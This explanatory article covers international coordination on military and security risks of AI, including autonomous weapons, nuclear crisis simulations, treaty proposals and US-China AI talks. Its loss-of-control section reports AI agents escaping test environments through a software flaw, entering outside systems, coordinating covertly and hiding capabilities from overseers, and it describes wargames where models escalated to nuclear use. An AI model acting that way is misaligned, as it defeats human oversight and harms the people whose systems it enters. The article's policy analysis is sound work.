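# International coordination among major powers on the military and security risks of AI

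## The risks that cross borders and the states that matter

International coordination on the military and security risks of artificial intelligence (AI) refers to governments' attempts to agree on limits, warnings and common rules for AI systems that could do harm beyond the country that builds or uses them. These attempts include treaties, joint statements and direct lines between capitals. The main dangers they address are weapons that select their own targets, the use of AI in nuclear and other crisis decisions, cyber and biological attacks aided by AI, and loss of human control over the most capable systems.

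Governments and scholars disagree about who must take part for rules on these dangers to be worth having. The major powers are the states whose absence could undo an agreement. They always include the United States and China, often Russia, and for some dangers the UK, France, India, Israel or the European Union. The list varies by danger because the means of doing harm may be found in armies, nuclear arsenals, laboratories, or the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI.

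### Autonomous weapons and AI targeting

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An example is a drone that searches an area, recognises a vehicle as a tank and dives on it without an operator's involvement. AI targeting is a wider practice, in which software sifts intelligence and recommends targets, and a person approves the strike. The difference between the two can be small, because a person who approves a recommendation within seconds adds little judgement of their own.

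Armed forces already use AI tools. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) lists targeting recommendations, autonomous manoeuvre and target acquisition among AI's military advantages, and cites recent battlefield use in Ukraine and the Middle East.

A state can write rules for its own forces. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June directive about AI in national security states that commanders and agency heads remain accountable for meeting their obligations at every level. Such a rule applies only to the American chain of command, not to Russian drones or Chinese exports, and a government that insists on human approval may fear that its weapons will lose to faster ones. A treaty would therefore suffer most from the absence of states that develop these weapons, fight with them or could sell them, chiefly the United States, China, Russia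 and Israel. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records a very large majority in the UN General Assembly, but a majority cannot disarm a producer that stays outside a treaty.

### Nuclear command and crisis decisions

AI can affect a nuclear decision even when humans control the launch. Software may filter warning data, estimate what an enemy intends, or draft the options that a leader has minutes to choose between. Faster decisions leave less time to question a false alarm, and one side's error can look like an attack to the other.

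In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London simulated such crises with three AI models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, on a scale from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. The program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more severe one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

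Every game included nuclear threats or posturing by at least one side. GPT-5.2 used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Two of its games ended in all-out nuclear war, both times because the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. Gemini once chose all-out war deliberately. No model chose any of the scale's eight concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the design cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

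A second experiment, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave lower figures. It put 76 escalation scenarios to eight American and Chinese models as multiple-choice questions. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers matched on only 43% of prompts. The rates from the two experiments are not comparable, because Payne's models played long contests that one side had to win, while the benchmark's models answered one question at a time. Neither experiment predicts what a government would do, and newer models have since replaced those in both. The inconsistency between runs is the more useful finding for diplomacy, because two governments in a crisis could each be reading AI advice that would have been different on another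 run, without knowing what advice the other had received.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues name them as the United States, Russia, China, the UK, France, India and Pakistan, which leaves out North Korea and Israel. Such a pledge covers the final decision but not the advice that leads up to it, and it applies only to the arsenal of the state that makes it, although a mistake by one state endangers others. A rule that binds India therefore does little to protect India if Pakistan stays out, and the same is true for the United States if Russia or China stays out.

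### AI-aided cyber and biological attack

AI models can help an attacker find flaws in software and write the code that exploits them. They might also help someone plan the production of a dangerous pathogen. Evidence of the cyber risk is easier to measure. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament in September 2026, the UK's minister for AI (Narayan, 2026) reported results that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had published that May. The length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or grown roughly fivefold each year, and the most recent models were well above that trend. For biology, the minister reported no attack, only preparation, with £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and the other on responding to incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out long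 tasks largely on their own.

Governments can do a good deal of defensive work alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the United States' Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which directs agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security. Such defences limit the damage from an attack but do not remove its source. An attacker in one country can strike a hospital in another, and carriers can spread an infection across borders. Open-weight models make the problem harder because anyone can download and run their trained parameters, and no government can recall such a model after release, whatever its law requires.

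The United States and China matter most for the supply of capable models, but France and other countries with open-weight developers also matter. For cyberattacks, so do states that direct or shelter hackers, such as Russia and North Korea. Biological risks involve the most countries, because a well-equipped laboratory in almost any country could be enough to make a weapon.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. The House of Lords Library, in a briefing for a debate in January 2026, describes two routes to it. In passive loss of control, people stop overseeing the system properly because its decisions are too fast or too opaque to follow, because they trust it too much, or because competition pushes them to automate more than they can supervise. In active loss of control, the system undermines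 oversight, for instance by hiding what it can do. It might do this because someone built it to, or because its training gave it goals that its developers did not intend.

The first well-known examples of the active route came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute each reported cases in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. According to Narayan, one agent exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. Agents got into real outside systems they were not supposed to reach. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through a channel nobody had planned. Some agents tried to get people to act for them in the real world.

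The minister also gave reasons for calm. All the incidents occurred during testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately lowered. Some tasks were impossible as set, and some models had been told they were in a simulation and continued to act as if they were after reaching the real internet. Existing good security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. However, the organisations whose systems the agents entered had all met their countries' cyber security standards.

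By the strict definition, these incidents were warnings of loss of control rather than actual loss of control, because people could still intervene. The AI Security Institute, for example, halted the relevant work once it detected its own incident. Only months earlier, the House of Lords Library had stated that experts agreed AI systems were not currently capable of undermining human control. The incidents made that statement outdated, because agents had now got around technical controls, though weak ones.

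Narayan called these risks "inherently transnational" because companies develop and deploy the systems across borders. An AI agent that escapes from a test in one country can reach computers in any other, and strict testing rules in London don't bind a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. The United States and China are indispensable to coordination because their companies train the most capable models. Other states become important if developers move there to escape limits or if they host large amounts of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI.

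No treaty fixes a list of indispensable states for any of the four dangers. The table follows from who holds the relevant means.

| Risk | States whose absence would matter most | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons and AI targeting | United States, China, Russia, Israel | They develop such weapons, fight with them or could supply them |
| Nuclear command and crisis decisions | United States, Russia and China; India and Pakistan; then the other nuclear-armed states | A crisis has two sides, and a rule on one side leaves the other's errors in place |
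| AI-aided cyber and biological attack | United States and China for models; Russia and North Korea for cyberattack; for biology, any state with advanced laboratories | Attackers need a capable model and a place to work |
| Loss of control | United States and China | Their companies train the most capable models |

### What it can mean to require every major power

People who argue that an AI agreement "needs China", or needs all the major powers, can have quite different things in mind.

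A government may be saying that it will limit its AI only if certain rivals accept the same limits. This condition is a policy, so the government can relax or drop it without asking anyone, and can negotiate in the meantime.

Treaty drafters can include a clause that keeps the treaty from entering into force until particular states have ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 such states and has never entered into force. Such a clause protects each state from being bound while a rival is not, but it also lets any listed state block the treaty for all the others.

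Full participation can also be a goal that a smaller group works toward. The group accepts limits at once, then tries to bring in the absent powers by persuading them, offering trade advantages or showing that the limits are bearable. The early members take the risk that the others never join.

Government policies and legal clauses of this sort are both participation conditions, because under them limits bind a state only if certain other states accept the limits too. The goal of full participation is not such a condition, since someone can want every major power to join an agreement eventually and still oppose waiting for them.

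How much participation matters also depends on the kind of agreement. A binding treaty creates legal duties for the states that ratify it and may include verification, the means by which parties check that the others comply. A political declaration records a shared view or intention without legal force. The countries at the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit signed one such declaration, the Bletchley declaration, which called for urgent work to understand AI risks, including loss of control, but set no limits on AI.

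Lonergan describes confidence-building measures as voluntary, non-binding steps meant to lower the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals less opaque to each other and helping them communicate. One example is the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The channel does not restrain either country's AI and has no means of enforcement. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant its use.

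Two governments can set up a hotline without involving other states or giving up any weapons or AI models. But a state that complies with a ban may lose something it values if a rival does not comply. Most of the debate over participation is therefore about binding limits.

### "Super intelligence" in White House documents

The term "super intelligence", or SI, can mislead readers of recent US government documents, because federal agencies now use it in place of "artificial intelligence". President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 "to replace the term", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (Wiley Rein, 2026) explains that the new term takes over the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. That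 definition would include an email spam filter. Existing laws and contracts keep the old wording. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

Researchers and campaigners use "superintelligence", usually as one word, much more narrowly, to mean AI that surpasses humans across nearly all mental tasks, which does not yet exist. Some of them want a moratorium, an agreed halt to its development until stated conditions are met. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 covers AI in general and is unrelated to such a halt. Berkowitz reported that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese government's account of the same summit, which Lonergan quotes, still uses "AI".

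### Five positions

The answers to the question of who must take part fall into five positions.

- Wait for all the major powers: a state should accept limits only when the same limits bind every major power, because restraint by some would hand an advantage to the rest.
- Begin with the United States and China: the two countries with the most capable AI should settle the first rules between themselves, and others can join later.
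- Begin with willing states: those ready to accept limits should do so now and work to bring in the absent powers.
- Go through the United Nations: every state should have a part in making the rules, since the harm could reach all of them.
- Keep the lead without a binding agreement: a state should stay ahead of its rivals and deter them, because it cannot rely on their promises.

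## Accept limits only if every major power is bound

The case for waiting until every major power is bound is strongest for superintelligence, because one developer anywhere could cause a catastrophe. A country that stops while another continues still faces that danger, and it has also given up income, military strength and any say in how its rival builds the system.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a partial halt would gain little time. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably be catastrophic. If the United States paused alone, they wrote, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but left other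 countries free to continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time others would need to reach the point where the leaders stopped, and nobody knows how much longer they would need to reach superintelligence.

The argument is weaker for some other dangers. A state that keeps autonomous weapons out of its own army spares the people those weapons would have hit by mistake, whatever its rivals do. It may lose military strength, but it removes part of the danger. With superintelligence, most of the danger could remain if even one developer continued.

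### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the argument. Two states each choose whether to race or restrain themselves. If both restrain themselves, each gets 2. If either races, the winner gets 10 and the other gets −5, whether it raced and lost or stood aside. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so each has an expected payoff of 2.5 before accounting for the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe subtracts 100 from each state's payoff. Its probability is p if both states race, q if only one does, and zero if neither does.

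A state that races alone therefore expects a payoff of 10 − 100q, and the state that does not race expects −5 − 100q. If both race, each expects 2.5 − 100p.

| Risk of catastrophe | One state's choice | Its payoff if the other restrains | Its payoff if the other races |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 5%, p = 10% | Restrain | 2 | −10 |
| q = 5%, p = 10% | Race | 5 | −7.5 |
| q = 10%, p = 15% | Restrain | 2 | −15 |
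| q = 10%, p = 15% | Race | 0 | −12.5 |

At the lower risk, racing is each state's best choice whatever the other does. Both therefore race and end at −7.5, although mutual restraint would have given each 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a state certain of its rival's restraint still gains 3 by racing.

An agreement in this situation needs an expected penalty for cheating greater than 3. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the penalty itself must exceed 6. If they catch only a tenth, it must exceed 30. The same penalty would also make restraint the better response to a rival that races, but only if somebody is still willing to impose it after both states have broken the agreement.

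At the higher risk, a state does better to hold back if it expects the other to do so, because it gets 2 from mutual restraint and 0 from racing alone. If it expects the other to race, it still does better to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can therefore both last, and which one the states reach depends on what they expect of each other. If r is the chance that the other state restrains, restraint is the better choice when 2r − 15(1 − r) is greater than −12.5(1 − r), or when r is above about 56%. Inspections help even without penalties, because they let each state see that the other has stopped. Browne (2026), a member of the House of Lords, assumes something like this higher-risk case in arguing that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control.

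The two cases switch at q = 8%, where racing alone is worth exactly 2. Governments that disagree about the danger can therefore need different things from the same agreement. A government that puts q at 5% needs a deterrent, while one that puts it at 10% needs reassurance about its rival.

The claim that stopping alone is pointless also depends on how much risk a second racer adds. It holds in both cases because the second racer adds only 5 percentage points. If it added more than 7.5, a state would do better to stop even while its rival raced. For example, with q at 10% and p at 20%, a state gets −17.5 by racing alongside its rival and −15 by stopping.

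This is a problem for people who defend the participation condition by citing the dangers of a race. In an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued that the more AI development becomes a race, the harder it is to keep AI safe. If that effect is large, each additional racer adds considerable risk, so a state has some reason to drop out even if others keep racing. The condition is easiest to defend when a second reckless developer adds little to the danger posed by the first.

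Suppose a third state stays outside the agreement and races, with q at 10% and p at 15%. If the first two keep their promises, each expects −15 instead of 2. Either could raise its expectation to −12.5 by joining the race, even if it trusts its partner completely, so the agreement that was stable between two states no longer is.

However, the two members may not need the third state to sign. They could try to make it unable to race, for example by denying it chips. If the two trust each other fully, restraint remains the better choice for both as long as the third state has less than about a 44% chance of mounting a serious race. At the lower risk, they would also need penalties to stop each other from cheating.

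### Conditional offers and reasons not to stop

Some governments and companies say they would stop if everyone did because they want their rivals to agree to the same terms. Others say it to justify carrying on. Both groups can be telling the truth, so their actions are better evidence of what they want. A government that wants a treaty can specify what proof of compliance it would accept and pay for research into how to obtain it.

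Scher and colleagues give an example of the second use. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, has indicated that he is in the race because he believes it would happen without him. Every developer could give that reason at once without having to propose anything to the others.

The protest group Stop the AI Race tried to get AI companies to turn this condition into a public commitment. SFist (2026) reported its plans for rallies in March 2026 outside the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The writer Robin Sloan, who joined the march, wrote that its only demand was for the head of every major AI laboratory to commit publicly to pausing frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". A company could make this pledge without giving anything up until all the others matched it, and the public would see which companies were holding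 out. The pledge requires the other pauses to be credible but leaves open how to verify them, which is the hardest part.

The group cited Hassabis as a precedent. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) places the interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause in building larger models, to give regulation and society time to adjust, if every other major AI company were ready to join. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes his reply: "I think so." He added that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as they neared artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches humans in all areas.

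The answer was about companies and did not mention a treaty. Chang's question also assumed universal agreement, which is the hardest kind to get. Someone can support a pause on that assumption and still race for as long as one competitor refuses.

Hassabis has not made universal agreement a condition for every safeguard. In the 2025 interview he said that rules on AI work only when most nations agree to them. In July 2026 he proposed a plan that would begin in the United States alone. Semafor reported that the country would set up a standards body, and developers would share new models with it 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, the frontier laboratories could coordinate a slowdown. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) added that he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other laboratory leaders and European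 officials on the plan.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published the most detailed draft treaty on superintelligence. They propose halting progress toward superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. The draft limits the compute used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

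- Up to 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report the training run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft prohibits training. For further training of a model that already exists, the prohibition starts at 10²³ FLOP.

When MIRI proposed these limits, the largest models had already exceeded them. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had taken about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Under the limits, people could keep using existing models, but developers could not train larger ones.

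A second limit, on hardware, would require owners to move any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, while 100,000 would need less than three hours. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, which have cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. Without that restriction, the hardware limit would have to fall every year until it covered ordinary computers.

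Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that a halt must extend to all countries to be effective, but the United States and China would form the first Executive Council, and other states would join them later. MIRI's summary of the agreement's fifteen articles mentions no minimum number or list of states that must ratify before it takes effect. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its legal status complicates membership. It could declare itself bound without signing, as it has already done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

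Council members would have more power than the other parties. They could veto the decisions of the agreement's technical body, and an amendment would take effect once the Council agreed, with no vote by the other parties. This would make the agreement quick to update, but states outside the Council would have to accept future rules they could not block.

States that stay out would face restrictions anyway. Parties would deny them AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and would help, or at least not hinder, each other's reasonable efforts to prevent superintelligence there. If credible evidence showed that a state was trying to build it, parties could impose sanctions, freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project by cyberattack or destroy its hardware by military force. A party that did so would have to publish its reasons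 and the conditions under which it would stop, and the Council would review whether the action was necessary and proportionate.

These powers would also apply to a party that left. It would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence.

The use of force is the weakest part of the design. Parties would promise not to treat a permitted strike as aggression or retaliate for it, but states outside the agreement would have made no such promise. Scher and colleagues base the power to strike on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which they read as allowing pre-emptive action. A nuclear-armed state outside the agreement could reject that reading and respond to an attack on a data centre as it would to any other attack. The threat of a strike is therefore most useful against states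 that cannot retaliate forcefully.

Scher and colleagues also list the drawbacks of their plan. It would mean giving up the American lead and useful AI capabilities, imposing losses on industry, and exposing some sensitive information to inspectors. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. A government that estimates a much lower risk, or expects safety research to keep up, could weigh the same drawbacks and reject the plan.

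### Conditional treaties and ControlAI's prohibition

Some proposals would halt AI development only if there is evidence of danger. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommended a treaty under which government testing bodies, often called AI safety institutes, would examine every model above a compute threshold during its development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and its parties "would need to include the US and China".

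This treaty would require less of a state at the start than MIRI's draft, because the state would accept testing first and a halt only if the results warrant one. But the treaty depends heavily on the quality of the tests, and Scholefield and colleagues report the UK institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. The parties would also have to agree on whose findings count, since in early 2025 China had no single official institute and five bodies shared similar functions. They would need a compute threshold too, and the earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

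In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed slowing AI development rather than halting it. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group recommends a deal among all major world powers, with a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. Companies in several countries would continue to develop AI, but slowly. The blog Planned Obsolescence likened the plan to an arms control deal that lets both countries take time over safety without fearing that the other will race ahead. This matches the higher-risk case in the worked example, where each state wants to restrain itself but needs to know that its rival is doing the same.

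ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for human control of AI, proposes banning superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), its founder, Miotti, argues that the United States should ban superintelligence development at home, adopt a policy of preventing it everywhere, and then work with other countries on an international ban under a "trust but verify" system. Members could use export controls, sanctions or cooperation between intelligence services against anyone outside the ban who tried to build superintelligence. An earlier draft by Miotti and Akash Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), called for a worldwide cap on training compute. Scholefield and colleagues report the cap as 10²¹ FLOP, reviewed at least once a year.

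Miotti does not make the American ban wait for China, so ControlAI's plan seeks worldwide participation but does not require it before the ban begins. In the worked example, stopping first makes sense if an extra racer adds a lot of risk, or if the country that stops can keep others from racing. Miotti relies on the second possibility. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines needed to make them, and Nvidia in the United States supplies most of the leading designs. Miotti also warns that this advantage may not last, because better algorithms and smaller hardware could put superintelligence within reach of groups that nobody can monitor.

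### The veto objection

The main objection to waiting for every major power is that it gives each of them a veto, which it can use to demand concessions. The state that fears the danger least has the strongest bargaining position, because it believes it has the least to lose from delay. Meanwhile, the others can justify continuing to compete to develop military AI.

One reply is to let a treaty enter into force before everyone has joined. The test-ban treaty shows the risk of requiring every important state to ratify. An AI treaty could instead require ratification by the United States and China, plus states that together hold, say, 95% of the world's AI chips, so that no smaller holder could block it alone. The right figure would depend on what the remaining states could build without help. But no such rule can remove the American and Chinese vetoes as long as either country could reach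 superintelligence by itself.

Penalties for outsiders can discourage states from using a veto. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others in which an international body certifies that states meet AI safety standards, and certified states restrict trade in AI products with the rest. If the United States and China adopted such a system, other states would have a strong incentive to join. Scher and colleagues likewise expect that a coalition led by those two could attract nearly all other states by offering access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, imposing sanctions. This is plausible for countries that import their chips, but it does not explain how to bring in the United States or China, whose support gives the penalties most of their force.

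Another reply is to begin with commitments that carry little risk. Scher and colleagues sketch a path in which the United States and China would first declare that neither would be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on the other's critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. They would then open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after that, and then write both into a full agreement. Each step would give each government some evidence about the other's conduct before it had to risk much by relying on it.

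However, a state can comply with every easy early step and still refuse to give up a lead in AI, so its compliance is weak evidence that it would. Gradual progress also takes time, and Scher and colleagues warn that the longer an agreement takes, the more chips will spread and the harder verification will become. They conceded in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not yet exist.

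Even if the United States and China both signed a treaty, each could still have a veto over inspections. MIRI's draft treaty allows short-notice inspections of suspected sites only if every member of the Executive Council agrees. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its intelligence services to judge whether to stay in the agreement.

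## Begin with the United States and China

Nobody can force the United States or China into a treaty on AI, so some people want the two countries to agree on the first rules between themselves and bring in others later. American and Chinese companies train the most capable models, and each government treats the other's progress as a reason to hurry. President Trump has said that beating China matters most in AI. China's latest five-year plan, which Lonergan quotes, calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Each government would have less reason to race if it could be more certain of what the other was doing.

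The worked example gives this position some support. At the higher risk, two states that trusted each other could both hold back as long as a third was unlikely to race seriously. Other developers would probably catch up eventually, so the two states would have to use any pause to bring others in.

So far, they have agreed to much less than a pause.

### The talks from 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them the previous November. The talks produced no joint statement. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese protested American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

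When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan). The statement covers only that decision and includes no way to check compliance, but it is more specific than most of what came later.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that such talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Both governments described the wider result of the visit as "strategic stability". Liu (2026) compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that Washington used the term for a set of practical deals, while Beijing used it for a doctrine covering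 the whole relationship.

By July, officials were planning a formal AI dialogue. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the dialogue because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Bessent had said almost the reverse in May. The disagreement may have helped, since people in both countries could believe their own side was negotiating from strength.

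On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Bessent met He Lifeng, China's vice premier for the economy, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the talks left out export controls on chips, the most contested part of the AI relationship. China's Commerce Ministry later described the exchange as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks on AI incidents have therefore grown out of a trade channel led by economic officials.

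During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to create a regular dialogue and an incident channel. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected these to cover how to test advanced models before release, how to keep human judgement in command, and how to alert each other to serious incidents (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026).

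Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

### Comparing the American and Chinese texts

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' September passages on AI. The Chinese passage is item 7 of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The sources for the last two rows of the table are a speech, interviews and a news agency's account, all from November.

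| Point | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
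| Planned work | Testing before release, human judgement, prompt alerts (Bessent) | No list beyond risks and benefits |
| Human role, after Shenzhen | Humans involved in military decisions (Bessent) | AI always under human control; no mention of military decisions |

The American and Chinese September passages match almost word for word. "SI" is only the American government's new name for AI. The American wording on the next exchange, unlike the Chinese wording, would allow a meeting before November.

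The November versions differ in substance. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview in which Bessent described the agreement in three ways. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first would cover a drone's choice of a single target, while the last would let a commander order an operation and leave the choice of every target in it to software. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the 2024 nuclear statement, because a person can be involved in a decision without being able to change it.

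China's published account of the meeting confirms none of the three. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should cooperate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Chinese government had said much the same in September. Xi's statement is compatible with Bessent's but commits China's armed forces to nothing specific, so the evidence for the military agreement is Bessent's own statement.

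Trump's account was vaguer. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. On the same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation that tried to control the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches.

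It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. By 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit opened, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two presidents talked about AI on 19 November, but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview described this as the promised round.

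### How an incident channel would work

An incident channel is meant to let one government warn the other about an AI accident before the other mistakes it for an attack. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and starts interfering with a Chinese electricity company's computers. A useful warning would have to pass through five steps.

1. The American company notices the escape and tells its government. The September passages do not mention companies, although companies run most of the systems concerned. If the company tries to contain the problem quietly, Washington has nothing to report.
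2. American officials decide whether the incident is serious enough for an alert. The governments have published no threshold.
3. An authorised office sends the message. Neither government has named one, and Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. A Chinese engineer would want to know which system had escaped, how it was getting in and whether anyone could still stop it. Some of those details would also expose weaknesses in American systems.
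4. An office in Beijing receives the message, confirms that it is genuine and passes it to the people who would otherwise respond to an attack, such as network defenders and military commanders. The governments have not said who would staff the channel.
5. The Americans try to stop the agent while the Chinese protect their network and, ideally, hold off any retaliation. Neither government has published a duty to answer an alert, share technical records or help with repairs.

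The threshold in the second step may be the hardest to agree on. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. A similar entry into a Chinese system would require an alert if the threshold were any uncontrolled entry into a government's computers, but not if it were damage. The two governments may also fear different things. Lonergan points out that China sees AI partly as a risk to the security of the regime and the Communist Party. Beijing could regard a chatbot that spreads damaging political material as a serious incident, while Washington might regard it only as speech.

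The two countries could also disagree about which of them should report an incident. Bessent spoke of incidents involving a country's own models. If a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government may not know about the attack, and may not accept that China should report it.

A working line is also of little use if officials decline calls or are afraid to answer them without instructions. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

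Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument, these gaps could lead one side to misread a technical event as an attack. An alert might not remove the doubt, because a government that had launched a real attack could also call it an accident. The receiving government would be more likely to believe a warning if earlier, smaller warnings had proved accurate.

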